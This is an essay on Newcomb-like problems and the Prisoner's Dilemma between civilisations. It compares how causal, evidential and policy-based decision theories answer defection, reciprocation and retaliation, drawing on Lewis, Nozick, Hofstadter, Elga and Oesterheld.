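# Newcomb-like problems between civilisations: does a counterpart that predicts you change the right response to defection?

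## The problem: a possible betrayal and a rival that may have foreseen it

In a Newcomb-like problem, someone has predicted what the chooser will do and has already fixed part of the outcome based on that prediction. Philosophers have argued about such problems since 1969, usually with an example involving one person, two boxes and some money. The same structure can arise between civilisations. Suppose that two of them, A and B, meet only once, and that each could gain by betraying the other. No court can enforce a promise between them, and neither can reward the other's good conduct in a later round. The three species in the novella *Three Worlds Collide* are in roughly this position. At least one side may also have predicted what the other will do.

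Without the forecast, this is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story in which two prisoners must separately decide whether to inform on each other. Each side can cooperate (C) by keeping to the arrangement that benefits both, or defect (D) by breaking it for its own gain. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

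If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore better for A by exactly 1 whatever B does, so decision theorists say that it dominates cooperation. B faces the same payoffs. If both civilisations reason this way, they get 1 each, although they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

The payoffs have to include everything that a civilisation cares about. If A cares enough about the harm it would do to B, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Arguing that A should cooperate because betrayal is cruel therefore doesn't solve the puzzle, since it amounts to giving A different payoffs.

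### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem named after him, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. Nozick asks you to imagine a being that, so far as you know, has never wrongly predicted your choices. It has also often correctly predicted the choices of other people, many of them similar to you, in the situation you now face.

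In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before you choose, the being has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

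One argument is the same dominance argument as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The million is already there or it isn't, and nothing you do now can change that. Either way, you leave with $1,000 more if you take both boxes.

The other argument compares expected values. Let the accuracy *p* be the probability that the prediction matches the actual choice, whichever choice that is. The expected value of one-boxing is then $1,000,000 × *p*, and that of two-boxing is $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.99, these are $990,000 and $11,000. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an encyclopedia entry that calls the predictor Omega, says that people who take one box tend to end up rich and people who take both tend to end up poor. In the same entry, the two-boxer replies that Omega has chosen to reward irrational dispositions, which is no reason to give up $1,000 once the contents of the boxes are fixed.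 Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, accepts that people who reason by the evidence tend to end up far richer in this problem, but denies that this vindicates their theory, because the success does not generalise to other problems.

Benford (2010), who published several papers with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box. Newcomb's reason was "why fight a God-like being?" Benford also quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but people divide about evenly over which choice it is.

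### From the predictor to the fellow prisoner

Both problems contain a dominance argument, and in both, the people who follow it seem to do badly. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, found a closer connection in the payoffs and called the dilemma a "symmetricized" Newcomb problem. The chooser's best outcome in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes when the being predicted one ($1,001,000). Next comes taking one when it predicted one ($1,000,000), then taking both when it predicted both ($1,000), and last taking one when it predicted both (nothing). A's payoffs in the dilemma, 4, 3, 1 and 0, follow the same order. Newcomb's being has no stated payoffs, but if it is given the same ranking as the chooser, and filling the opaque box counts as its cooperative move, the result is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

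Brams then extended the assumption of predictability from one player to both, treating one as a leader and the other as a follower, and argued that this offers a way out of the dilemma. Brams discusses arms races as one application, and they resemble the situation between A and B much more closely than Newcomb's boxes of money do.

The two problems share a ranking but still differ. In Newcomb's problem the million depends on a forecast of what I do, whereas in the dilemma my payoff depends on what you do. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that this difference is inessential. He first retells the dilemma with Newcomb's money. Each of two separated prisoners can "rat" by taking a transparent box with $1,000 in it. If a prisoner declines, the partner receives $1,000,000. If both rat, they get $1,000 each. If both decline, they get $1,000,000 each. If only one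 rats, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the partner gets nothing.

From my side, three things are then true. I can take or leave a thousand. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now has any effect on whether I get it. And I get it if and only if you leave your thousand. Newcomb's problem shares the first two features, so the whole argument turns on the condition for getting the million. Lewis begins with Newcomb's version and rewrites it in stages:

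1. I get my million if and only if someone predicts that I will leave my thousand. The prediction need not come in advance. Making it early is one good way to ensure that my choice cannot affect it, but a simultaneous or later prediction would serve as well, provided that I cannot affect it.
2. I get my million if and only if some potentially predictive process comes out in a way that could warrant that prediction. Nobody has to draw the inference. A computer could send a pulse of current to a machine that delivers the money, and my decision problem would be the same.
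3. I get my million if and only if my replica leaves its thousand. Simulation is the predictive process *par excellence*: copy me, put the copy in a copy of my predicament, and see what it does. The copy might be flesh and blood, or a pattern of bits in a computer, and it might be a good copy or a rather poor one.
4. I get my million if and only if you leave your thousand. The most readily available replica of me is another person in the same predicament, and my fellow prisoner is one.

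The last condition is the one that the dilemma started with. Much depends on how poor a replica may be before the step from 3 to 4 fails, and Lewis gives an exact answer. Let *r* be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Let *a* be my degree of belief that the process gets me right if I take the thousand, and *b* my degree of belief that it gets me right if I leave it. Measured in millions, and by the non-causal rule of expected value that Lewis takes from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, taking the thousand is worth *r* + (1 − *a*) and leaving it is worth *b*. Leaving it comes out ahead when

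(*a* + *b*) / 2 > (1 + *r*) / 2.

With *r* = 0.001, the average reliability has to exceed 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Below that figure, ratting is rational according to both arguments.

The table for A and B has exactly the form of Lewis's boxes, since A receives 3 if B cooperates and a further 1 if A itself defects. So *r* is 1/3 and the threshold is 2/3, which is much higher than 0.5005 only because the payoffs are different. When the gain from betrayal is small compared with the gain from the other side's cooperation, even a crude resemblance between two civilisations makes the arguments conflict. As the gain from betrayal grows, this happens only if B is a fairly good predictor of A or fairly like it.

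Lewis concludes that those who one-box and those who stay loyal to a like-minded partner hold "one opinion in two guises", and that the same goes for their opponents. Lewis is one of the opponents, and would take the thousand and defect however reliable the predictive process and however alike the partners. Accepting that the two problems are the same therefore doesn't determine what to do in either. It does remove a popular excuse for ignoring Newcomb's problem, that it is too bizarre to teach anyone anything, since Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in real life. Some philosophers accept the identity only in part. Sobel, for example, holds in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems.

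Two civilisations can face a Newcomb problem in two ways. B may be a predictor in the ordinary sense, meaning that it forms a belief about A's choice before A makes it, or before B can see it, and can act on that belief. B might have studied A's history or simulated A's government. Or B may have made no forecast but be similar enough to A that its own decision is evidence about A's.

On the first route, much depends on how B uses its forecast, not just on whether B can predict A. Newcomb's being is a reciprocating predictor: it cooperates if and only if it predicts cooperation. A best-responding predictor chooses the move with the highest payoff for itself, given the choice it predicts. With A's and B's payoffs, and with both moves hidden until the end, it always defects, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if A cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if A defects. A would gain nothing from being perfectly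 transparent to such a rival.

It also matters that A and B meet only once. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2005) starts from Lewis's identification and applies standard results about repeated games to conclude that the chooser should take both boxes if the game happens once and one box if it recurs indefinitely. On this account, both answers seem plausible because Nozick's story doesn't specify which game the chooser is in. (Strictly, indefinite repetition allows self-interested players to sustain cooperation but doesn't require them to cooperate.) Anyone who pictures A and B as neighbours with a long future will find cooperation sensible for reasons unrelated to prediction. Arbital's entry rules this out by stipulating that Omega never plays with the same person twice, and the same stipulation holds for A and B.

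The 2005 paper also argues that predicting the other side accurately needs no supernatural ability, because two players who face symmetrical payoffs and both try to maximise them will tend to behave alike. This argument applies only if both sides reason in the same way, which is a large assumption to make about aliens.

### Three choices that "response" runs together

The question of how a civilisation should respond to a rival's actual or expected defection covers at least three decisions. They differ in what A knows when it chooses and in what is left to win or lose. Time runs from left to right in each row.

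| A's choice | Prediction | B's act | What A observes | A's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Defect or not, with B's move unseen | B predicts whether A will cooperate | B cooperates or defects | Nothing yet | A cooperates or defects; both moves then come to light |
| (b) Repay or exploit cooperation | B predicts whether A will repay it | B cooperates | B's cooperation | A cooperates or defects |
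| (c) Retaliate or not | B predicts whether A would retaliate | B defects, while A cooperates | B's defection | A retaliates or lets it pass |

Choice (a) is the one Brams and Lewis discuss. A does not know B's move, all four outcomes in the table are still possible, and A's own choice may be evidence about which column it is in. This timeline has no retaliation because the encounter ends when the moves are revealed.

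In choice (b), B has cooperated first. Perhaps it has dismantled its defences because it judged that A would do the same. Because A can see B's move, the right-hand column of the payoff table no longer applies, and A gets 3 for repaying B's cooperation or 4 for exploiting it. A no longer needs its own choice as evidence of what B has done. But B cooperated because it predicted that A would repay it, so if A exploits B, the prediction was wrong. If B predicts very accurately and cooperates only when it expects cooperation in return, a civilisation that would exploit B will seldom see B cooperate first.

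Choice (c) begins after A has cooperated and B has defected, leaving A at 0 and B at 4. Once A has observed the defection, it can retaliate, which lowers its own payoff by *k* and B's by *h*. Retaliating leaves A with −*k* and B with 4 − *h*; otherwise they stay at 0 and 4. Retaliation happens within the same meeting, so it cannot influence what B does next time, and it does not recover the 3 that A had hoped for. The relevant forecast is now whether A would retaliate, rather than whether A will cooperate, as in (a) and (b). B has defected either because it expected no retaliation, because it expected some but thought the gain was worth it, or without making any forecast.

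A civilisation need not respond the same way in all three cases. It might cooperate while B's move is hidden but exploit B after seeing it cooperate. Or it might cooperate in both of those cases and see no point in revenge if B has defected.

### The theories that give the answers

Three families of decision theory supply most of the arguments about these choices.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent treats as fixed anything its act cannot influence, such as a prediction B has already made.

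An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) treats each possible act as evidence about the outcome and chooses the act with the best expected outcome. It weights each possible payoff by its probability given the act, whether or not the act would cause that payoff.

Policy-based theories, such as functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), evaluate the agent's decision procedure, or its policy (a rule that gives an act for every situation it might observe), instead of the single act. The Alignment Forum's entry *Newcomb's Problem* describes a closely related group, logical decision theories, under which an agent should decide as though it were choosing the output of its own decision algorithm, with that output affecting both the agent's act and the predictor's forecast.

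Philosophers disagree even about Newcomb's original problem. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39.0% of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned toward taking both boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned toward taking one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. (The total exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) Another 714, or 40% of everyone who completed the survey, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Among those who chose exactly one of the two options, two-boxers led by about 56% to 44%. The exact margin deserves little weight, because the respondents come from every branch of philosophy and only 23% of the philosophers in the target population completed the survey. But if Lewis is right, the same split applies to choice (a), and two-boxers are committed to defecting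 against a B whose move they cannot see.

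## Causal decision theory: a past prediction is no reason to cooperate

In choice (a), where B's move is still hidden, a causal decision theorist treats B's forecast as fixed, along with anything B did because of it. Let *q* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B cooperates. Since A's act has no effect on B's, the same *q* goes into both calculations:

- Cooperating is worth 3*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 3*q*.
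- Defecting is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 1.

Defecting scores 1 more than cooperating whatever *q* is, so A doesn't need to know how likely B is to cooperate or how accurate B's forecast was.

The result depends on using the same *q* in both lines. If B predicts A well, or closely resembles it, then B is much more likely to cooperate given that A cooperates than given that A defects, and using those two conditional probabilities instead could reverse the result. Causal decision theorists don't use these probabilities, which measure how well A's act predicts B's rather than how it affects B's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is good news about the twin but doesn't influence the twin.

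Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), describes the disagreement using two kinds of conditional sentence. One-boxers find "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire" convincing. Two-boxers are persuaded by the thought that if they took only the opaque box, which they are not going to do, they would end up $1,000 worse off. Both conditionals can be true of the same person. The second is false only if we let it "back-track", so that a different choice now would mean a different prediction yesterday. Lewis sets that reading aside because choosing differently would not change what happened yesterday. His own decision theory is the one in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), or close to it.

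A causal reasoner can still accept that its own choice is evidence about its counterpart's. If A defects, it should bet that B has defected too, and if A cooperates, it should bet that B has cooperated. Stalnaker (1980) makes this point about Newcomb's problem and adds that it is no reason for regret, because a different choice would have changed only "the fair betting odds, not the facts".

A version of the story by the decision theorist James Joyce, which Greene quotes, makes this easier to accept. On Monday, a psychologist who predicts you very well stops you on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. Last Friday, the psychologist paid $1,000,000 into your account if they predicted you would refuse the offer, and nothing if they predicted you would accept. With the million in a bank account instead of a box in front of you, it is much harder to feel that refusing the $1,000 could help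 put it there.

I find another argument, reported by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, at least as strong. A friend who had looked inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever they had seen. For A, the friend would be a spy who has read B's orders. The spy would recommend defecting in either case, since A gets 4 instead of 3 if B has ordered cooperation, and 1 instead of 0 if B has ordered defection. A has no such spy, but it already knows what the spy would advise.

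In choice (b), A has seen B cooperate, so *q* is 1 and A exploits B to get 4 instead of 3. B may have cooperated only because it expected A to repay it, but A already has the benefit of B's cooperation and would gain nothing more by repaying B.

### What retaliation changes

Lewis argued for defection on the condition that nothing I do now affects whether I get my million. Retaliation is different, because it comes after the act and depends on it. Suppose that B will observe a defection and punish it with probability *r*, at a cost of *H* to A. Cooperating is still worth 3*q*, but defecting is now worth 3*q* + 1 − *rH*. Defection loses its advantage once *rH* exceeds 1. With *r* = 0.5 and *H* = 3, the expected punishment is 1.5, so defecting is worse than cooperating by 0.5. (The estimate of *r* has to allow for the chance that B, once betrayed, sees no point in paying for revenge.)

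This assumes that B punishes A's defection whether or not B cooperated. If B retaliates only when it has cooperated and been betrayed, the expected punishment is *qrH*. With the same numbers and *q* = 0.5, that comes to 0.75, and defecting is again better by 0.25. So a civilisation that expects its neighbour to defect is harder to deter with this kind of threat.

B can give A a causal reason to cooperate without predicting anything. If B can detect defection and punish it, A has a reason to cooperate in order to avoid the punishment, just as it would to avoid a fine. But if B destroys one of A's outposts because it *predicts* that A will defect, A loses the outpost whether or not it then defects, so a causal reasoner ignores the loss when deciding. Good surveillance is therefore more useful to B than good prediction for influencing such a reasoner at the moment of choice.

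### Binding oneself before the forecast

Causal decision theory can favour a commitment to cooperate if A makes it before B's forecast. Suppose that B is a reciprocating predictor with an accuracy *p* of 0.9. If A binds itself to cooperate, B will probably foresee this and cooperate, so A's expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. If A does not bind itself, it knows that it will defect. B will probably foresee that too, so A's expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. A should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.4 of its payoff to make the commitment.

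For other levels of accuracy, the commitment is worth 3*p* − (4 − 3*p*), or 6*p* − 4. This is positive only when *p* is above 2/3, the same threshold that Lewis's formula gives for these payoffs. Against a best-responding predictor, the commitment leaves A worse off, because B defects anyway and A gets 0 instead of 1.

Causal and evidential theorists agree about all this. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. Committing here means turning your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision, which takes more than a promise or a firm resolution. A civilisation might do this by handing its side of the arrangement to machinery that no later government can override, or to a program that B can read.

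The same reasoning doesn't lead A to cooperate if B has already made its forecast. Before the forecast, A's commitment can raise the probability that B cooperates, because it is one of the causes of B's prediction. Afterwards *q* is fixed, and binding itself to cooperate only lowers A's payoff by 1. An A that had already bound itself would now accept a loss of up to 1 to be released. The commitment is worthless if B can foresee that A will find a way out, so it has to hold even when A later judges, correctly on the causal view, that it would do better to defect.

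A causal reasoner can hold that it is rational to become a civilisation that cooperates but not rational to cooperate, though this can look incoherent. The philosopher David Gauthier originally assumed that if we reasonably acquire a disposition because it will make our lives go better, it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejects this assumption. He grants that we may be too transparent to fake a disposition, so it could be in our interests really to be disposed to carry out our threats, but he denies that it follows that carrying them out is rational. The same reasoning can apply to cooperation. The disposition is beneficial because B detects it, but acting on it later loses 1 and gains nothing.

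People find it hard to keep the two questions apart. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, the one-boxers often argued that committing to one box would make the million likely to be there. That is an excellent argument for someone who learns about the problem in advance, but it doesn't apply to an A that first hears of B after B has made its forecast. Such an A defects unless it fears retaliation.

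### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known complaint against causal decision theory is that its followers end up poorer. Suppose 100 cooperating civilisations and 100 defecting ones each meet a reciprocating predictor, and the forecasts are right exactly 90% of the time.

| | 100 that cooperate | 100 that defect |
|---|---|---|
| B cooperated | 90 get 3 each | 10 get 4 each |
| B defected | 10 get 0 each | 90 get 1 each |
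| Average | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Cooperators do about twice as well as defectors on average, and the gap is far wider with the payoffs in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers use this gap to challenge the claim that two-boxing is the smart choice, an objection known as "why ain'cha rich?"

Causal theorists answer by reading the table row by row. Whether B cooperated or defected, defectors got 1 more than cooperators facing the same move. The cooperators are ahead only because most of them met a B that had cooperated. Lewis replies on behalf of two-boxers that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, since "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He takes from Gibbard and Harper the moral that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Lewis prefers "pre-rewarded" to "rewarded", because the irrational act doesn't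 cause the reward.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops this reply with a variant called Bluecomb, in which the million is in the opaque box if a reliable observer judged yesterday that you have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box each month and almost always leaves with $1,000,000. Green, who doesn't, takes both and almost always leaves with $1,000. Blue is much richer but has passed up an extra $1,000 every month, and nobody would take Blue's wealth as evidence of good decisions. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan to look for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Only people with the property usually get the chance to win a million, so Wells attributes the difference in wealth to unequal opportunities, as with Blue and Green.

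The obvious objection is that eye colour has nothing to do with how someone decides, whereas the predictor is looking for whatever will produce the decision. Greene similarly argues that Newcomb's predictor doesn't reward irrationality. It rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever theory or habit leads to it. B would likewise cooperate with a civilisation that it expected to cooperate out of simple loyalty. Greene thinks that people who judge rationality by the effects of single acts should accept that rational agents end up worse off here. If we compare decision theories instead of acts, the theories that recommend one-boxing do better. I think Greene is right about what the predictor rewards, but this doesn't refute the causal theorist, who can drop the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality and still argue from the rows of the table.

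Lewis hoped both sides could at least agree that a sufficiently good predictor can make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be, but he concluded that they can't and called the result a standoff. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on the million will go to people who make the choice that is irrational by *evidential* standards. If the announcement is convincing, making that choice becomes excellent evidence of getting the million, which makes it rational by evidential standards and so contradicts the original description. An evidentialist can therefore never knowingly be in the two-boxer's position, and can consistently go on treating the two-boxers' poverty as a sign of their mistake.

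Wells tries to break it with a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You can take the box for free, which gains $1,000 on average, or buy it for $3,000, which loses $2,000 on average. A predictor has forecast whether you will buy, and has set a light as follows:

- If the box contains the cheque and the forecast is that you will take it for free, the light is on.
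- If the box contains the bill and the forecast is that you will buy it, the light is off.
- Otherwise the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

You can look at the light for nothing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

If the predictor is perfect, an evidentialist who sees the light on will buy the box. With the light on, the predictor expected a purchase only if the box holds the cheque, so buying is evidence of a certain gain of $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill and an expected gain of about $2,667. The evidentialist also buys if the light is off, because buying then has an expected loss of about $3,667, while taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000. An evidentialist who foresees buying in either case pays the $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. The causalist looks, ignores the light,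 takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The causalist can then ask why the evidentialist isn't rich, and nobody can blame the predictor, because the coin settled the contents before the predictor did anything.

I doubt that this will convert many evidentialists, who can reply that at each step they took the option with the best expected return given their evidence at the time. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post that shares its title with Lewis's paper, Schwarz argues that such arguments beg the question whichever side uses them. Comparing people's winnings is informative only if they faced the same choice, and the two sides disagree about what counts as the same choice. For the evidentialist Arif Ahmed, two people face the same choice if they have the same information when they choose. Schwarz, a two-boxer, also requires everything outside their control to be the same, including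 the contents of the opaque box. He admits that he has no neutral argument for this and thinks that Ahmed has none either. *Richness and rationality* likewise argues that the complaint doesn't settle whether causal decision theory is adequate.

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) offers causalists a more constructive reply, in a dialogue where the two-boxer reaches a new causal theory. On this theory, the mark of rationality is long-run wealth *creation* rather than long-run wealth. Read loosely, that fits the table above, where defectors usually start with less but add 1 to whatever B has left them.

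### The costs on both sides

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play, makes both positions look terrible. Professor Causey works in a building whose electrical outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that you will touch it, it gives you a shock if you do and a slightly worse one, remotely, if you don't. If it predicts that you won't, it never shocks you, and it plays a pleasant melody if you touch it. Touching is better whatever the outlet predicted, so Causey touches every outlet. He gets a shock every time, and nobody has ever heard the melody. The children, cats and first-year students who wander through the building leave the outlets alone and are mostly fine.

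Professor Evidentia is about to fire a stun gun at a visitor, for the visitor's own good. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether she would fire. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave the visitor twenty shocks then, each as painful as the stun gun's. Firing is therefore good evidence that the visitor avoided those shocks, although Evidentia agrees that it will cause nothing except pain. When the visitor tries to tell her what happened last week, she puts her fingers in her ears, because if she knew, she would see no point in firing and would refrain, and the device would have predicted that.

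The visitor thinks that both professors are mad. They reply that their situations differ only in superficial details, and that almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both are irrational. An A that follows causal decision theory is in Causey's position, because it can expect to find that B has defected, but cooperating would still have left it with 0 instead of 1. An A that cooperates because its choice is good evidence about B is in Evidentia's position, because it accepts a certain loss of 1 for an act that it knows will do it no good.

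Elga suspects that the details of the stories mislead us, and doesn't conclude that both theories are wrong. For instance, we may half-believe that Causey's outlets are ordinary, in which case touching them is foolish by causal standards too. Elga also notes that causal theorists can reply that Causey may be irrational for continuing to work in that building, or for not having turned himself into someone who leaves the outlets alone, but that neither failing counts against causal decision theory. The same reply applies to a causal civilisation that expected to meet accurate reciprocating predictors and could easily have bound itself, but didn't. Its failure to do so before the forecast was a mistake by its own standards, but cooperating now wouldn't correct it.

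## Evidential decision theory: cooperate when your choice is good evidence of theirs

An evidential reasoner uses the conditional probabilities that a causal reasoner sets aside. It gives each act the value

V(act) = Σ Pr(state | act) × U(act, state).

Here the states are the moves B might have made, Pr(state | act) is the probability of each move given what A does, and U is A's payoff. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) presents this formula alongside the causal one, which differs only in using Pr(state) instead of Pr(state | act). If A's act is no evidence about B's move, the two probabilities are equal and the theories agree.

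Against a reciprocating predictor with accuracy *p*, the formula gives expected payoffs of 3*p* for cooperating and 4 − 3*p* for defecting, so cooperating is better when *p* exceeds 2/3. The causal reasoner used these same payoffs to decide whether to bind itself before the forecast. The evidential reasoner acts on them without being bound, even if B made its forecast a century ago.

We can also derive the threshold from what A gives up by cooperating. Cooperating lowers A's payoff by 1 whatever B has done, and B's cooperation raises it by 3. So A should cooperate if the probability that B has cooperated given that A cooperates exceeds the probability given that A defects by more than 1/3. At *p* = 0.9 these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of 0.8.

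A predictor can have a good track record and still leave the margin at zero. Suppose 95% of civilisations defect and B forecasts defection for all of them. B is right 95% of the time, but it would have defected against A in any case, so the margin is zero and A should defect. B's accuracy raises the margin only if B is good at recognising cooperators as well as defectors. The evidential reasoner also defects against a best-responding predictor, which defects whatever it foresees.

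### The general threshold

Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation, for a lone defector), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the "sucker's" payoff, for a lone cooperator). Cooperating is worth *p*R + (1 − *p*)S and defecting *p*P + (1 − *p*)T, so cooperating is better when

*p* > (T − S) / [(R − P) + (T − S)].

If the forecast is right, A gets R − P more by cooperating than by defecting; if it is wrong, A gets T − S less. In a Prisoner's Dilemma T − S is always larger than R − P, so the threshold is above one half.

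This comes to 2/3 for A and B and 0.5005 for Newcomb's original sums, the same as Lewis's formula gives. Unlike Lewis's formula, the version with four letters doesn't assume that defecting gains the same amount whatever the other side does. If a lone defector could get 10 instead of 4, because betrayal would let it seize everything B owns, the threshold would rise to 10/12, or about 0.83.

### Superrationality and quasi-causing

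If A and B reason alike, A's decision is evidence about B's even if B has made no forecast. Hofstadter (1985) argues in *Metamagical Themas* that between fully rational players this evidence is conclusive. If reasoning alone settles what to do, it must give everyone the same answer, just as two students who separately divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So rational players either all cooperate or all defect. Each would rather all cooperate, so each cooperates. Hofstadter calls players "superrational" if they reason this way and take into account that the others do too.

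Hofstadter holds that you should cooperate even when the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes in front of you. Suppose the envelopes contained answers to the division problem, and you were about to write 49 when you found your mistake and corrected it to 39. You would now expect to find 39 in the envelopes, even though your correction did not change their contents. He also checks whether players could do better by rolling dice to decide. With A's and B's payoffs, if both cooperate with probability *x*, each player's expected payoff is 1 + 2*x*, which is highest when both are certain to cooperate.

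A causal theorist can accept nearly all of this. If reason gives both sides the same answer, and the answer is to defect, then both defect and get 1 each. Hofstadter's analogy even helps the causal theorist, because a schoolgirl who would prefer the quotient to be 40 doesn't get to count that as a reason for writing 40. For the argument to go through, the right answer has to depend on how good it would be if everyone gave it. Evidential decision theory supplies that missing premise by ranking acts according to what they indicate, so superrationality is better seen as an application of the theory than as a separate argument for it. (Most of the friends to whom Hofstadter put the dilemma defected.)

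In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie thinks that "evidence" is too weak a word. He imagines meeting his mirror-image double in a deterministic, perfectly symmetrical universe. If he threw a stone at a bird, his double would throw one at another bird. The double's own hand causes the second throw, but Leslie can guarantee it by throwing his own stone. He calls this "quasi-causing" and holds that it is just as good as causing for getting things done.

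Quasi-causation can also work backwards in time. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has a computer model of Leslie that runs faster than he does. By taking both boxes, Leslie quasi-causes the model to have already taken both. The predictor saw the model do this and left the opaque box empty. Leslie's choice is therefore linked to the empty box by one backward step of quasi-causation, followed by ordinary causation.

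Leslie then puts himself in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a replica on a screen that has copied his every gesture for hours. He can press a button for an extra thousand minutes out of prison, but he and the replica each get a million if neither presses it. The dominance argument tells him to press. Leslie replies that one could draw up the same four boxes if an actor were deliberately imitating him and occasionally slipped up, and there the argument would plainly be a mistake. He thinks it is equally a mistake with the replica, and that this remains true if the replica matches him 92% of the time or even 51%. (The 51% depends on the size of his prizes. With A's and B's payoffs it would fall far short of 2/3.)

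The example of the actor shows that a dominance argument needs more than a table of payoffs, because one must also know that the columns don't depend on the rows. But the actor depends on Leslie causally, so a causal theorist would cooperate with the actor too. This leaves open the original question between the two theories, which is whether non-causal dependence should count in the same way. The story of the double mostly adds considerable intuitive pressure, since few people would feel comfortable pressing the button when facing someone who mirrored them so faithfully.

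### Civilisations that never meet

On the evidential view, A and B don't have to be in contact. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extends superrationality to civilisations so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. The argument needs four premises:

1. The universe is large enough, or there are enough universes, to contain a great many civilisations.
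2. Some of them think about problems like this one much as we do, so our decision is evidence about theirs.
3. A way of making decisions doesn't fix what a civilisation values, so some of these like-minded civilisations want quite different things from us.
4. They care about what happens in places they will never reach, and each can sometimes advance the others' goals cheaply where it is.

Suppose A cares only about reducing suffering and has nearly eliminated it at home. With its remaining resources it can reduce suffering a little more, worth 1 by its own standards, or it can found a happy society of artists and scientists, worth 100 to distant civilisations that care about such things. Somewhere a civilisation devoted to art probably faces the reverse choice. It already has all the art it could want and has neglected a great deal of suffering that it could easily relieve. Although neither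 side will ever find out what the other did, A's helping the art-lovers is evidence that they, or others like them, help the cause A cares about.

To cooperate here, each civilisation pursues, in its own region, a weighted sum of the goals of all the like-minded ones. Oesterheld works out how much weight A's own goals should get in a simple case. Suppose *n* civilisations always decide alike, and each chooses between a benefit *b* to itself and a benefit *c* to each of *k* others picked at random. If they all help, each of the *n* decisions has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting A, so A's expected benefit is *kc*. Helping is better whenever *kc* > *b*. When *k* is 1, A should help a stranger whenever it can do more for the stranger than for itself, so its own goals get no priority.

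Oesterheld argues that A should not expect to do better by settling on the rule "everyone cooperates except A", because every other civilisation has the same reasons to like the rule with its own name in it. If A adopts its version, it should expect the others to adopt theirs, and then nobody cooperates.

Suppose ten civilisations with different values each run one world, and each cares equally about what happens in all ten. A world run entirely for its owner's values is worth 10 to the owner and 1 to each of the others. A world run on a compromise plan is worth 3 to everybody. If every civilisation runs its world for its own values, each gets 10 + 9 × 1 = 19, and if all ten compromise, each gets 10 × 3 = 30. But whatever the others do, a civilisation that compromises gives up 7 in its own world, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players who never interact. On the causal view, any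 similarity between the civilisations is irrelevant because no world has any effect on another, so each civilisation should do what is best in its own.

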